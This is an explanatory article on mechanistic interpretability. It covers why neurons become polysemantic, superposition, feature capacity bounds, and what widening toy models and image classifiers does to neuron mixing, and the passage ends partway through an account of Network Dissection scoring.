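# How network width affects polysemantic neurons, and why neurons can stay mixed when width is ample

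## What is a polysemantic neuron, and what does it mean to widen a network?

A polysemantic neuron is a unit of an artificial neural network that responds to several unrelated properties of the input, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars. A monosemantic neuron responds to only one property. The distinction matters most in mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain what a network computes from its internal parts, because a single label can't describe a polysemantic neuron. The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is that the network has more properties to represent than it has neurons. If so, neurons in wider layers should be less polysemantic. Researchers have tested that prediction in toy networks, image classifiers and language models, and some of them found neurons that stay polysemantic even when the network has enough neurons to give every property its own.

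### Neurons, features and width

A network passes its input through a sequence of layers. Each neuron in a layer takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant (the bias) and applies an activation function. The result is the neuron's activation. A common activation function, the ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. The width of a layer, m, is the number of neurons in it. In a convolutional layer, where the same weights slide across the whole image, "neuron" means one channel.

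Suppose a photo classifier has a layer of width 512, which turns a photograph of a dog on a lawn into 512 numbers. If later layers can use those numbers to detect the dog, then "contains a dog" is a feature, a property of the input that the network represents. The letter n stands for the number of features. Most photographs contain no dog, so this feature is sparse, meaning that it is absent from most inputs. Sparsity is common. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) observe in *Toy Models of Superposition* that most positions in an image contain no curve or dog head, and that most words in a text do not refer to Martin Luther King.

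"Feature" is hard to define more precisely. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions: any function of the input, any property that a human would understand, and any property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. They used the last one and acknowledged that it is slightly circular. The circularity is serious for a question about width, because the definition assumes that enough neurons would separate all features. Toy models avoid this problem because the experimenter generates the inputs, so each input coordinate is one feature by construction and the number of features, n, is known.

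Unit 4e:55 in InceptionV1, an image classifier from Google, is a well-documented mixed neuron. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes how it responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. To find out whether these had something in common, the researchers used feature visualization, which adjusts an image until it excites the neuron strongly. The resulting images showed cat eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, but no subtle property that they share. In a later layer of the same architecture, Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022) found a neuron that responds to dog noses, metal poles and possibly boats, which they describe in *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*.

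Other neurons in InceptionV1 have a single meaning. An early layer has a family of curve detectors, each of which responds to curved lines of one orientation with a radius of around 60 pixels. Olah and colleagues understood these well enough to write the weights of a working replacement by hand. That is harder with mixed neurons, because if a neuron with five meanings feeds another neuron with five meanings, the single weight between them covers 25 possible connections.

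Whether a neuron counts as polysemantic depends on whether the inputs it responds to are unrelated. InceptionV1 also has a neuron that responds to dog heads facing left and to dog heads facing right, and nobody counts it as polysemantic, because both are views of the same thing. Language makes the judgement harder. A neuron that fires for "financial bank" and for "river bank" looks mixed, but it may only track the word "bank" before the network has determined which meaning applies. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) attributes most of the polysemanticity that standard metrics detect to shared word forms like this. A neuron could also respond to a single property that humans have no name for, in which case its inputs would look unrelated to an observer.

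### Superposition and interference

The m activations of a layer are the coordinates of a point in an m-dimensional space, with one axis per neuron. Researchers generally find it useful to think of a feature as a direction in that space. A feature may lie along one neuron's axis, but it may also be a combination of several neurons. Write W₁ for the direction of feature 1 and x₁ for how strongly that feature is present. The layer's activation vector is then the sum

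h = x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + … + xₙWₙ

To read feature 1 back, a later layer can project h onto W₁. If all directions have length one, the result is

W₁·h = x₁ + x₂(W₁·W₂) + … + xₙ(W₁·Wₙ)

The first term is the right answer. The remaining terms are interference, the error that other features cause because their directions overlap with W₁. Features at right angles to W₁ add no error.

An m-dimensional space has room for only m directions at right angles to one another, but the number of almost perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with m. In superposition, a layer uses this extra room to represent more features than it has dimensions. The features' directions overlap, and the network tolerates or filters out the resulting interference. Olah and colleagues saw what they took to be a case of superposition in InceptionV1, where one layer has a clean car detector and the next spreads the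 car feature over several neurons that mostly detect dogs. This saves the network a neuron, and later layers can still tell cars and dogs apart as long as the two seldom appear together.

A simple example has two neurons representing three features. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) places the three feature directions at 120° to one another, so that each pair has a dot product of −½. When only feature 1 is present, at strength 1, the projections onto the three directions are 1, −½ and −½. A ReLU then sets the two negative values to zero, which recovers the features exactly. When all three features are present at equal strength, the directions cancel and the activation vector h is zero, so later layers cannot distinguish this input from one with no features. Representing three features with two neurons is more attractive when the features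 are sparse, because they rarely occur together.

### Mixed neurons without superposition

Polysemanticity is a property of neurons, which are the axes of a layer's activation space, whereas superposition depends on the directions of the features and how many there are. A layer can have polysemantic neurons without superposition, even with only two neurons and two features.

Let feature 1 lie along (1,1)/√2 and feature 2 along (1,−1)/√2. The overlap between the two directions is (1·1 + 1·(−1))/2 = 0, so they are at right angles and do not interfere. The activations are

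- neuron 1: (x₁ + x₂)/√2
- neuron 2: (x₁ − x₂)/√2

Both neurons respond to both features, so each would be called polysemantic. The features can still be recovered exactly, since adding the two activations and dividing by √2 gives x₁, and subtracting them and dividing by √2 gives x₂. There are as many neurons as features, and the feature directions are rotated by 45° from the arrangement in which each feature has its own neuron. Shi and colleagues use the same rotation to argue that superposition needs to be defined in terms of feature directions, because a rotation changes which neurons look mixed but not the overlaps between features.

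In a purely linear network, rotating the activations doesn't change the output if the next layer's weights include the reverse rotation. An activation function such as ReLU changes this. Suppose both neurons have a ReLU and feature 2 is present alone at strength 1. The rotated activations are 0.71 and −0.71 before the ReLU, and 0.71 and 0 after it. Reversing the rotation then gives ½ for feature 1, which is absent, and ½ for feature 2, which is fully present. If each feature had been on its own axis, the ReLU would have changed nothing. Because the ReLU acts on each neuron separately, the neuron axes are no longer interchangeable with other directions, which helps explain why some neurons are clean.

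A layer in this situation has a privileged basis, meaning that something in the network or its training makes the individual neuron axes special. Training can do this without the activation function, commonly through an L1 penalty, a term in the training loss proportional to the sum of the activations' absolute values. For one feature at strength 1, that sum is 1 in the aligned arrangement and 0.71 + 0.71 = 1.41 in the rotated one. Some layers, such as word embeddings and the residual stream (the running total that a transformer language model passes from layer to layer), have no privileged basis, so it makes little sense to ask whether a "neuron" there is mixed.

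Experiments support the role of the activation function. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) used activation functions built to single out a set of directions different from the neuron axes. After training, the activations clustered only around the new directions.

A privileged basis favours clean neurons but doesn't guarantee them. In the example above, with feature strengths between 0 and 1, a bias of 0.71 on neuron 2 keeps its sum from going negative. The ReLU then leaves the sum unchanged, the next layer can subtract the constant, and both neurons stay mixed. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a change of basis to explain neurons that Dreyer and colleagues had found in the image classifier ResNet50, one of which responds to lipstick and wild boars. The algebra is right, but it is only part of an answer for real networks, because in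 a layer with a privileged basis one still has to explain why training settled on a rotated arrangement.

Rotation is not the only route to mixing without superposition:

- Noise during training can spread one feature over several neurons. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, list this among the hypotheses for polysemanticity, with random dropout (switching off neurons at random during training) as the typical source of noise.
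- The computation itself may call for mixed inputs. The product xy equals ((x + y)² − (x − y)²)/4, so a layer that multiplies two features can sensibly have neurons that respond to their sum and their difference.
- Random starting weights can happen to give two features to the same neuron, and training can then reinforce the accident. Lecomte and colleagues (2024), in *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, call this incidental polysemanticity.

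None of these requires n to exceed m.

### What "wider" can mean

Researchers describe at least three different operations as widening a network, and the operations need not have the same effect on mixed neurons.

**Dense widening** adds fully connected neurons for the same task, so the number of weights grows too. Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022) used it in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*. They compressed 512 sparse features into 64 input numbers and trained a small network to recover the originals, varying the number of neurons between input and output. Each extra neuron adds 64 incoming and 512 outgoing weights, so going from 512 to 1,024 neurons adds almost 295,000 weights. The task and the features stay the same, which makes n/m easy to control, but a wider network needs more computation.

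**Fixed-weight widening** adds neurons while holding the number of nonzero weights constant. In *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters*, Kong, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) took a nearly trained network and split each neuron into several sub-neurons, dividing its inputs among them without overlap. Because the split also duplicates the outgoing weights, they removed the smallest weights to restore the original total. This separates the effect of more neurons from the effect of more weights, but each neuron also reads fewer inputs and so has fewer opportunities to mix them.

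**Scaling up** a language model increases its width, depth and training data together, and presumably also the number of features it represents. The extra width may then hold extra features without reducing the crowding. In the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, when features far outnumber dimensions, doubling the number of dimensions doubles the number of features that the network learns. Comparing a small language model with a large one therefore cannot isolate the effect of width.

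### What "less mixed" can mean

We can measure mixing by the number of mixed neurons in a layer, the share of neurons that are mixed, or the share of features that have a neuron to themselves. Widening a layer can increase all three, so it can look worse by the first two measures and better by the third. Imagine 100 features in a layer of 100 neurons, of which 70 are clean, each for a different feature, and 30 are mixed. Suppose that doubling the width gives 90 features one clean neuron each and leaves the other 110 neurons mixed. The number of mixed neurons rises from 30 to 110 and their share from 30% to 55%, but the share of features with their own neuron also rises, from 70% to 90%. The wider layer would be better for somebody who only wanted to find a clean neuron for a given feature.

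Something similar happens in practice. Jermyn and colleagues divided each neuron's response to its strongest feature by the sum of its responses to all features, and called the neuron monosemantic if this ratio exceeded 0.999. In one network with 1,024 neurons, 503 of the 512 features had exactly one monosemantic neuron and 5 had two. So 99% of features had at least one, but only 513 neurons, about half the layer, were monosemantic. The rest included mixed neurons and some whose weights were too small to matter. As the layer grew, the number of monosemantic neurons kept rising, but their share of the layer peaked when there was one neuron per feature. Jermyn and colleagues suspected that the largest networks would have scored higher with longer training, so the peak may be partly a result of when they stopped. Some decline is expected anyway, because a layer with far more neurons than features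 has neurons left over once each feature has its own.

For networks trained on real images or text, the share of features with their own neuron is the most informative of these measures. It is also the hardest to obtain, because nobody has a full list of the features, so experimenters use proxies that mostly describe neurons rather than features.

When a layer has more features than neurons, the pigeonhole principle rules out a separate neuron for each feature, as *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) notes. Even then, only one neuron has to be mixed. With 600 features and 512 neurons, 511 neurons could in principle each represent one feature and the last could take the other 89, though later layers could hardly tell those 89 apart. How far the mixing actually spreads depends on how training divides the layer's dimensions among the features. *Polysemanticity and Capacity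 in Neural Networks* (Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues, 2022) calls the fraction that a feature gets its capacity. When neurons outnumber features, mixing is no longer unavoidable, but rotation, noise and accidents of initialization can still produce it. A study of width therefore has to separate the mixing forced by a shortage of neurons from the mixing that has other causes, which extra neurons may not remove.

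## Why would more neurons per feature reduce mixing?

The prediction that wider layers mix features less comes from work on networks that have more features than dimensions. Elhage and colleagues studied this case in networks small enough to inspect completely, and Scherlis and colleagues calculated how the dimensions are divided among the features. The calculation gives a reason to expect that extra width reduces mixing, and it also shows when the reduction would be small.

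### The toy autoencoder

An autoencoder is a network that squeezes its input through a narrow layer and tries to reproduce the input on the other side. Elhage and colleagues fed theirs artificial inputs x with n coordinates, each of which is one feature. A coordinate is zero with probability S and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1, so a value of S close to 1 means sparse features. The network turns the n inputs into m hidden numbers, with m smaller than n, and reads them back:

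h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Column i of the matrix W is the direction wᵢ that feature i has in the hidden layer. The transpose of W reads the features back out, so the weights are called tied. The bias b has one entry per feature. For a feature that the network doesn't represent, the bias supplies the feature's average value. For the others, a negative bias pushes small amounts of interference below zero, and the ReLU then sets them to zero.

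Training minimizes the importance-weighted squared error, averaged over inputs:

L = Σᵢ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

The importance Iᵢ measures how much an error in feature i increases the loss. In a dog-breed classifier, a feature that detects floppy ears would have high importance.

The hidden layer of this network has no activation function and so no privileged basis. Elhage and colleagues could therefore use the basic model to study overlap between features, but they needed a modified version to study neurons.

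### Sparsity, importance and crowding

One experiment used 20 features and 5 hidden dimensions, with each feature 0.7 times as important as the one before it. When all features were always present, the network gave the five most important ones a dimension each, at right angles, and ignored the other fifteen. As the features became sparser, the network represented more than five of them by letting their directions overlap. The overlap began among the less important features and reached the most important ones last. A network with 80 features and 20 dimensions behaved similarly.

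In a smaller example with five features and two dimensions, the network represented only the two most important features when all five were dense. At 80% sparsity it represented four, as two antipodal pairs (features pointing in opposite directions). At 90% it represented all five, as the corners of a pentagon.

The loss explains why sparsity matters so much. Take an input with a single feature present at strength 1, and ignore the bias. Summed over the possible choices of that feature, the loss is

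Σᵢ Iᵢ (1 − ‖wᵢ‖²)² + Σ_{i≠j} Iⱼ ReLU(wᵢ·wⱼ)²

The first sum is the loss from representing a feature weakly or not at all, and the second is the loss from interference. Without the output ReLU, the second sum would contain (wᵢ·wⱼ)², so every overlap would add to the loss, and representing more than m features would never reduce it. With the ReLU, a negative overlap adds no loss when only one of the two features is present. An antipodal pair has the most negative overlap possible, and it causes errors only when both features appear at once.

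Shi and colleagues work this out for two features and one dimension, where each feature is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. If the network stores one feature and always outputs zero for the other, its expected squared error is p. If it stores them as an antipodal pair, it is right unless both are present, which happens with probability p². It then gets both wrong, for an expected error of 2p². Sharing is better whenever p is below ½, and at p = 0.01 its error is fifty times smaller. (A network that always guessed the average for the dropped feature would do slightly better than p, which lowers the crossover somewhat.)

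Whether two features share a dimension depends on their relative importance and how often they are present. Elhage and colleagues studied models with two features and one dimension, varying the second feature's importance from a tenth to ten times that of the first, and the probability that a feature is present from 1 down to 0.01. The second feature was either dropped, stored alongside the first, or given the dimension to itself. The boundaries between these outcomes were sharp enough that Elhage and colleagues compared them to phase changes in physics.

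The remaining quantity is m/n, and here width helps less than one might expect. With 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the number of dimensions per represented feature depended on sparsity and hardly at all on n or m, provided that n was much larger than m. This is why doubling the width, as mentioned earlier, only doubled the number of features. A bound adapted from compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, is also proportional to m. If each feature is present with probability q, m dimensions can hold at most on the order of m/(q·ln(1/q)) features. Ignoring the constant factor, that is about 22 features per dimension at q = 0.01 and 145 at q = 0.001. In a model like this, widening the layer reduces crowding only once it starts to run out of features to add.

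### From clean to mixed neurons

To study neurons, Elhage and colleagues put a ReLU on the hidden layer, so that h = ReLU(Wx). They used 10 features and 5 neurons, with each feature 0.75 times as important as the one before. Because such small networks are hard to train, they trained 1,000 for each case they showed and kept the one with the lowest loss.

| Probability that a feature is present | Features represented | Monosemantic neurons | How the other neurons share |
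|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or more | 5 | 5 | none do |
| about 0.2 to 0.5 | 6 | 3 | two neurons hold three features |
| 0.15 | 7 | 2 | three neurons hold five features |
| 0.12 | 7 | 1 | four neurons hold six features |
| 0.05 to 0.08 | 8 | 0 | five neurons hold eight features |
| 0.04 or less | 10 | 0 | each feature has its own pair of neurons |

The network in the last row uses a simple code. Five neurons form exactly ten pairs, so each of the ten features can have its own pair. As sparsity rises, the network represents more features but has fewer neurons that respond to only one.

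Elhage and colleagues point out a weakness in their model. Copying the input doesn't require a ReLU, and the network avoids using one when it can, for example by adding a positive bias, as in the rotated two-neuron example. They therefore switched to a task that does require one, outputting the absolute value of every feature. Since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), a network needs two neurons per feature if features don't share neurons.

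With 100 features, 40 neurons and each feature 0.8 times as important as the one before, all neurons were monosemantic when features were present at least 30% of the time. At 10%, a few neurons were slightly mixed. At 3%, a small number were highly mixed, and these held the features of low importance. At 0.1%, every neuron was highly polysemantic. At intermediate frequencies, many neurons had a large weight for one feature and small weights for others. Someone who looked only at the inputs that most excite such a neuron would think it was monosemantic.

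Both experiments varied sparsity and kept the numbers of neurons and features fixed. They show that crowding produces mixed neurons and that the least important features mix first, but the effect of widening the layer has to be inferred from how the network divides its dimensions.

### Feature capacity

Scherlis and colleagues measure that division with feature capacity, the fraction of a dimension that a feature has to itself:

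Cᵢ = ‖wᵢ‖⁴ / Σⱼ ⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩²

Here ⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩ is the dot product of the directions of features i and j. The numerator is the square of feature i's dot product with itself, so it measures how strongly the layer represents that feature. The denominator adds up the squared dot products of feature i with every feature, including itself. If no other feature overlaps with feature i, the two are equal and Cᵢ = 1. Any overlap increases the denominator and so lowers the capacity. A feature that the layer doesn't represent has capacity 0 by convention.

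If the features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, and a later layer reads feature i by projecting h onto wᵢ, then Cᵢ is the share of the reading's variance that comes from feature i. A capacity of 0.4 means that 40% of the variance comes from feature i and 60% is interference from other features.

Two of the shapes from the toy autoencoder are easy to check:

- In an antipodal pair, the directions are 1 and −1 in a single dimension. Each feature has a squared dot product of 1 with itself and 1 with its partner, so C = 1/(1 + 1) = ½. The two capacities sum to 1, the number of dimensions that the pair uses.
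- In a pentagon of unit vectors, each feature has two neighbours at 72° and two at 144°. The dot products are 0.309 and −0.809, whose squares are 0.095 and 0.655. The denominator is 1 + 2(0.095) + 2(0.655) = 2.5, so C = 1/2.5 = ⅖. Five of these sum to 2, again the number of dimensions.

In general, the capacities cannot sum to more than m. In their proof, Scherlis and colleagues treat the overlaps of feature i as a vector gᵢ = (⟨wᵢ, w₁⟩, …, ⟨wᵢ, wₙ⟩) in a space with one axis per feature. The i-th entry of gᵢ is ‖wᵢ‖², so Cᵢ is the square of that entry divided by the squared length of gᵢ. This is the squared cosine of the angle between gᵢ and the i-th axis.

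Every list gᵢ is a combination of the m rows of W. All n lists therefore lie in one flat subspace with at most m dimensions. The squared cosine between an axis and any vector in a subspace can't exceed the squared length of the axis's projection onto that subspace. So Cᵢ is at most the squared length of the projection of axis i, and when we add up these squared lengths over all n axes, the total is exactly the dimension of the subspace. Hence

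C₁ + C₂ + … + Cₙ ≤ m

Each neuron adds one unit of capacity, which the layer can use for one feature or divide among several.

### Where the capacity goes

Scherlis and colleagues then ask which division of the budget gives the lowest loss. They assume that extra capacity for a feature never increases the loss, and prove that any division that gives each feature a share between 0 and 1 corresponds to some matrix W.

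Extra capacity never hurts, so the best division uses all of it. If moving a little capacity from one feature to another would lower the second feature's loss by more than it raised the first's, the division wasn't the best. At the optimum, then, a little more capacity must reduce the loss by the same amount for every feature whose capacity is strictly between 0 and 1. A feature keeps a full dimension if, even at that point, a little more capacity would reduce its loss by more than this shared amount. A feature gets no capacity if even the first small amount would reduce its loss by less.

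So the most important features get a dimension each, moderately important ones share, and the least important are dropped. This pattern requires diminishing returns, where the first bit of capacity benefits a feature more than the last. If returns increase instead, a half-represented feature gains more from extra capacity than an unrepresented one. The best allocation then gives each feature either a full dimension or none, so no features share.

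To find out which case applies, they solved a small network exactly. Its target is a weighted sum of squares, y = Σ vᵢxᵢ², where vᵢ is the importance of feature i. The features are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. Each of the m neurons squares a weighted sum of the features, and the network outputs the total of these squares plus a constant. When a neuron's sum includes two features, squaring it produces interference in the form of a product term, x₁x₂, that the target doesn't contain.

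Write ℓᵢ for ‖wᵢ‖², the strength with which the network represents feature i, and k for the kurtosis of the features, which here is just the average of x⁴. Scherlis and colleagues show that the expected squared error is

L = (k − 1) Σᵢ (ℓᵢ − vᵢ)² + 2 Σᵢ ℓᵢ² (1/Cᵢ − 1)

The first sum is the error from representing features at the wrong strength. The second is the interference, which vanishes when every represented feature has capacity 1. Surprisingly, each term in the second sum depends only on one feature's own strength and capacity, even though interference involves pairs of features. The factor k − 1 multiplies only the first sum, so a higher kurtosis makes interference matter less relative to the error in the first sum.

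The gain from a little more capacity for feature i is 2(ℓᵢ/Cᵢ)². Once ℓᵢ takes its best value for a given capacity, the ratio inside the bracket becomes

ℓᵢ/Cᵢ = (k − 1)vᵢ / (2 + (k − 3)Cᵢ)

The threshold follows from the denominator. If k is above 3, the denominator grows with Cᵢ, so each further increase in capacity lowers the loss by less than the previous one, and sharing can be optimal. If k is below 3, the denominator shrinks, so each increase lowers the loss by more, and the best network gives the m most important features a full dimension each and drops the rest. If k is exactly 3, the kurtosis of a Gaussian, the gain is constant, so equally important features can divide the total capacity in any way with the same loss.

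### The threshold in terms of sparsity

Kurtosis is high when a variable is usually near zero and occasionally far from it, which is what sparse features do. Suppose that a feature equals +1 or −1 with total probability p, both signs being equally likely, and 0 otherwise. Its mean is 0, its variance is p, and its fourth moment is also p, because 1⁴ = (−1)⁴ = 1. The kurtosis is the fourth moment divided by the squared variance:

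k = p/p² = 1/p

A feature's kurtosis exceeds 3 when the feature is present on less than a third of inputs. If it is present on half of all inputs, its kurtosis is 2, and the best network doesn't share dimensions between features. If it is present on 1% of inputs, its kurtosis is 100, and sharing is optimal over a wide range of importance.

The cutoff of ⅓ is specific to this distribution. For a feature that takes a uniformly random value between −a and a when present, Scherlis and colleagues calculate a kurtosis of 9/(5p), so sharing can be worthwhile for p up to 0.6. A feature that is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise has to be centred before the formula applies. Its kurtosis is then 1/(p(1 − p)) − 3, which rises above 3 as p falls below about 0.21.

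The figure of 3 also depends on the model, which assumes independent features and a network of squaring neurons with squared error, as Shi and colleagues stress. Scherlis and colleagues checked how far the pattern generalizes by training networks with ReLU and with GeLU, a smooth relative of ReLU, as well as Elhage-type networks. In their own model, every activation function produced an abrupt switch between dropping a feature and fully representing it at low sparsity, and a region of sharing at high sparsity. The Elhage-type networks had a larger sharing region, much of which had capacities stuck near ½, the value for antipodal pairs.

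### What happens as the layer widens

We can now follow one list of features as the layer grows. Take six features with importances 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, each of which is present with probability 1/9, so that k = 9. Let λ stand for the value of ℓᵢ/Cᵢ at the going rate. With k = 9, features with vᵢ above λ get a full dimension, those below λ/4 get nothing, and those in between get a capacity of (4vᵢ/λ − 1)/3. For each width, λ has to be chosen so that the capacities sum to m. The result is:

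| Width m | v = 6 | v = 5 | v = 4 | v = 3 | v = 2 | v = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.06 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.03 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.86 | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.14 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.78 | 0.22 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At width 1, four of the six features share a single dimension and the other two are not represented. Each extra neuron lowers λ, which gives the most important features a full dimension one after another, until there are as many neurons as features (m = n) and none has to share. For a given set of sparse features, a wider layer is therefore predicted to give more of them their own dimension, in order of importance. If the same six features were dense, with a kurtosis below 3, they would not share dimensions at any width, and a wider layer would only drop fewer of them.

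The number of features that share neurons doesn't fall steadily toward that endpoint. Going from one neuron to two raises it from four to five, because a previously dropped feature starts sharing too. Going from four neurons to five leaves it at two, because one feature gains a full dimension and the least important feature takes its place among those sharing.

With a longer list of features, this replacement can continue over a very large range of widths. For k = 9, the features that share dimensions are those with importance between λ/4 and λ. Suppose importance falls as 1/i, so that the hundredth feature is a hundredth as important as the first. If the layer gives F features a full dimension each, it also represents features F + 1 to about 4F in shared dimensions. Three quarters of the represented features then share dimensions, and this fraction stays the same as the layer widens until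 the list runs out. If importance instead falls by a fifth with each feature, a factor of four in importance covers only about six features at any width, so the fraction that share shrinks towards zero as m grows.

Elhage and colleagues listed as an open question whether superposition would go away with scale, and what the importance curve would have to look like for that to happen. In this model, extra width reduces mixing if the curve is steep but does little if it has a long tail, and nobody knows the curve for a real network.

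### A dimension of one's own is not a neuron of one's own

Capacity depends only on the dot products between feature directions, and rotation doesn't change them. Each feature in the rotated two-neuron example still has capacity 1. So even at m = n, every feature can have capacity 1 while every neuron is mixed.

In the network from which Scherlis and colleagues derived their threshold, all rotations of a solution have the same loss, even though the neurons have a nonlinear activation function. The network adds up the squares of its neurons, and that total is the squared length of the activation vector, which doesn't change under rotation. The model predicts when features have to share dimensions, but nothing in it favours placing a feature on a neuron's axis. An argument for clean neurons has to add something that favours the axes, such as the ReLU in the absolute-value task.

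Two layers with the same capacities can differ greatly in how many features each neuron mixes, depending on how the features share dimensions. Scherlis and colleagues prove that in any layer that uses its full budget, the features divide into blocks, with interference only within a block. An antipodal pair is a block of two features, and a pentagon is a block of five. With small blocks, one can choose the axes so that each neuron mixes only a few features. The quadratic network puts all of its shared features into one large block, so each neuron is likely to mix many.

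The calculation also describes the best network, which training may not find. Elhage and colleagues saw gradient descent get stuck in one arrangement of features when another had lower loss, even with five features in two dimensions.

### How few neurons can compute many features

Besides storing features and reading them back, a layer has to compute new features from old ones, which also affects how much width the network needs. Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, studied networks that compute n output features at once, each the logical AND of two input features, such as "contains a dog" and "contains a lawn". Both the inputs and the outputs are in superposition, and only a few inputs are present at a time.

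The lower bound comes from counting the bits that the weights must hold. One architecture must be able to compute any ordered list of n such outputs by changing only its weights. The same n outputs can be ordered in n! ways, so the weights must hold at least log₂(n!) bits, or roughly n·log₂ n. A network with a fixed number of m × m weight matrices and a fixed number of bits per weight holds on the order of m² bits. So m² must be at least on the order of n·log n, and the network needs at least on the order of √(n·log n) neurons. Adler and Shavit extend the argument to networks that make errors on some inputs.

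They also constructed a network that comes close to this limit, using on the order of √n·log n neurons and making no errors. When each input affects only a few outputs, each output is computed through its own channel, but the channels are in superposition, so they share neurons. A later study by Adler and colleagues found the same technique in small networks trained in the ordinary way.

For a million outputs, ignoring constant factors, the lower bound is about 4,500 neurons and the construction uses about 20,000. A simpler network would use a million neurons, one per output, each computing the AND of two on/off features as ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1). Storing which of n = one million sparse features are present takes on the order of log n dimensions, or about 20. Computing the outputs therefore takes far more neurons than storing the features takes dimensions, but still far fewer than one neuron per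 feature.

With between roughly √n·log n and n neurons, a network can compute all its outputs exactly while its neurons stay mixed. On this task, one could therefore widen a layer from 20,000 neurons to 200,000 without creating any need for clean neurons. *Compressed Computation* (2025) goes further and infers from the bounds that models are likely to face strong pressure to compress their computation into as few neurons as possible.

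That inference is weaker than the mathematics behind it, because the bounds establish what weights can do but not whether training finds such weights. In an experiment that Shi and colleagues review, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) trained a layer of 50 neurons to apply a ReLU to each of a larger number of sparse features. With squared error, the network computed half the features and dropped the rest, even though features could have shared neurons. When they raised the exponent of the loss, which penalizes large errors more heavily, the network spread each feature over 5 to 7 neurons, and each neuron helped compute 10 to 12 features. Elhage and colleagues did find sharing with squared error in the absolute-value task, so the outcome depends on the task and the loss. Shi and colleagues also point out that the lower bound applies to an architecture that must handle every list of outputs,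 and that a network for one task can be smaller.

Mixing also saves neurons rather than weights. The n·log n bits are necessary at any width, so packing the computation into fewer neurons doesn't reduce the information the weights must hold. Whether mixing is worthwhile then depends on the resources each neuron uses. Elhage and colleagues similarly point out that if a network only spent computing time on the neurons that are active for a given input, splitting a mixed neuron into one neuron per feature would take no extra time, except where the features would have interfered anyway. Ordinary dense layers spend the same time on every neuron, active or not, so sharing neurons has an advantage.

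### Correlated features

Almost everything above assumes that features occur independently, so that the overlap between two of them is pure noise. Elhage and colleagues also tried correlated features. Their networks placed two features at right angles where possible if they appear together, and in opposite directions if they never do, since their interference then does no harm. Overlap is still a cost here, and the network avoids it where it would do the most damage.

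*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) shows that overlap can also help. Suppose, as an extreme case, that two features are always present together and at the same strength x. If both share the same direction in a single dimension, with length 1/√2, the activation is (x + x)/√2 = √2·x, and projecting it onto either direction gives exactly x. Half of each reading comes from the other feature, and each has a capacity of only ½, yet a second dimension would not make the readings more accurate. Two such features could be called a single feature, but the effect also holds in part when features are merely correlated. The earlier experiments used different data. In most of them, features that appeared together still had independent strengths, so knowing one strength revealed little about the other.

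For a more realistic test, Prieto and colleagues trained the toy autoencoder on Wikipedia text. Each of the 10,000 features recorded whether a given common word appeared in a passage. In the trained network, "December" helped reconstruct "Christmas", and the twelve months lay in a circle in calendar order. With 200 hidden dimensions, words with related meanings formed clusters. The clusters were weaker at 800 dimensions, as one would expect if extra width separates features.

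Overlap between correlated features returned when Prieto and colleagues trained the wider network with weight decay, a penalty on the sum of the squared weights. Representing n features separately takes a total squared weight of about n, whereas an arrangement that exploits the correlations needs only about m. Weight decay therefore favours overlap even when the network has room for less of it. Language models are commonly trained with weight decay, so the pressure to separate correlated features may be weaker than the capacity argument suggests.

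The width prediction still held when the network had as many dimensions as features. In a smaller experiment with 12 features whose correlations formed a ring, the network arranged the features in a circle when it had fewer than 6 dimensions and in antipodal pairs when it had 6 to 10. At 12 dimensions, it represented every feature at right angles to the others, and the correlations no longer showed in the weights. These autoencoders have no activation function on the hidden layer, so the experiment shows how the feature directions relate to each other but not whether they line up with neurons.

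## What happened when image classifiers were widened?

Nobody has a full list of the features in a network trained on photographs, so researchers have to test the width prediction there with a substitute. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) counted how many concepts from a fixed list, which people had labelled in images, matched a neuron. The count rose when they tripled the width of a layer. Later researchers asked people to judge individual neurons in models of different sizes and found no benefit from scale. In one comparison, the neurons of wide networks were harder to interpret than those of narrow networks.

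### How Network Dissection scores a neuron

The concepts come from Broden, a collection that Bau and colleagues assembled from five existing image datasets. Its 1,197 labelled concepts include colours, textures, materials, object parts, objects and scenes. For most concepts, the labels mark the exact pixels where the concept appears, but texture and scene labels cover the whole image.

A neuron in a convolutional layer produces a map of activations, with one value for each position in the image. Network Dissection treats this map as an attempt to mark one of the concepts, and scores the attempt as follows:

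1. Run every Broden image through the network and record the neuron's activation at every position.
2. Find the value that the neuron exceeds at only 0.5% of positions.
3. Enlarge each activation map to the size of its image and keep the pixels above that value. These pixels form the neuron's highlighted region, M.
4. For each concept, compare M with the labelled region L, using the images that have labels of the same category.

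The comparison uses intersection over union, the number of pixels in both regions divided by the number in at least one:

IoU = |M ∩ L| / |M ∪ L|

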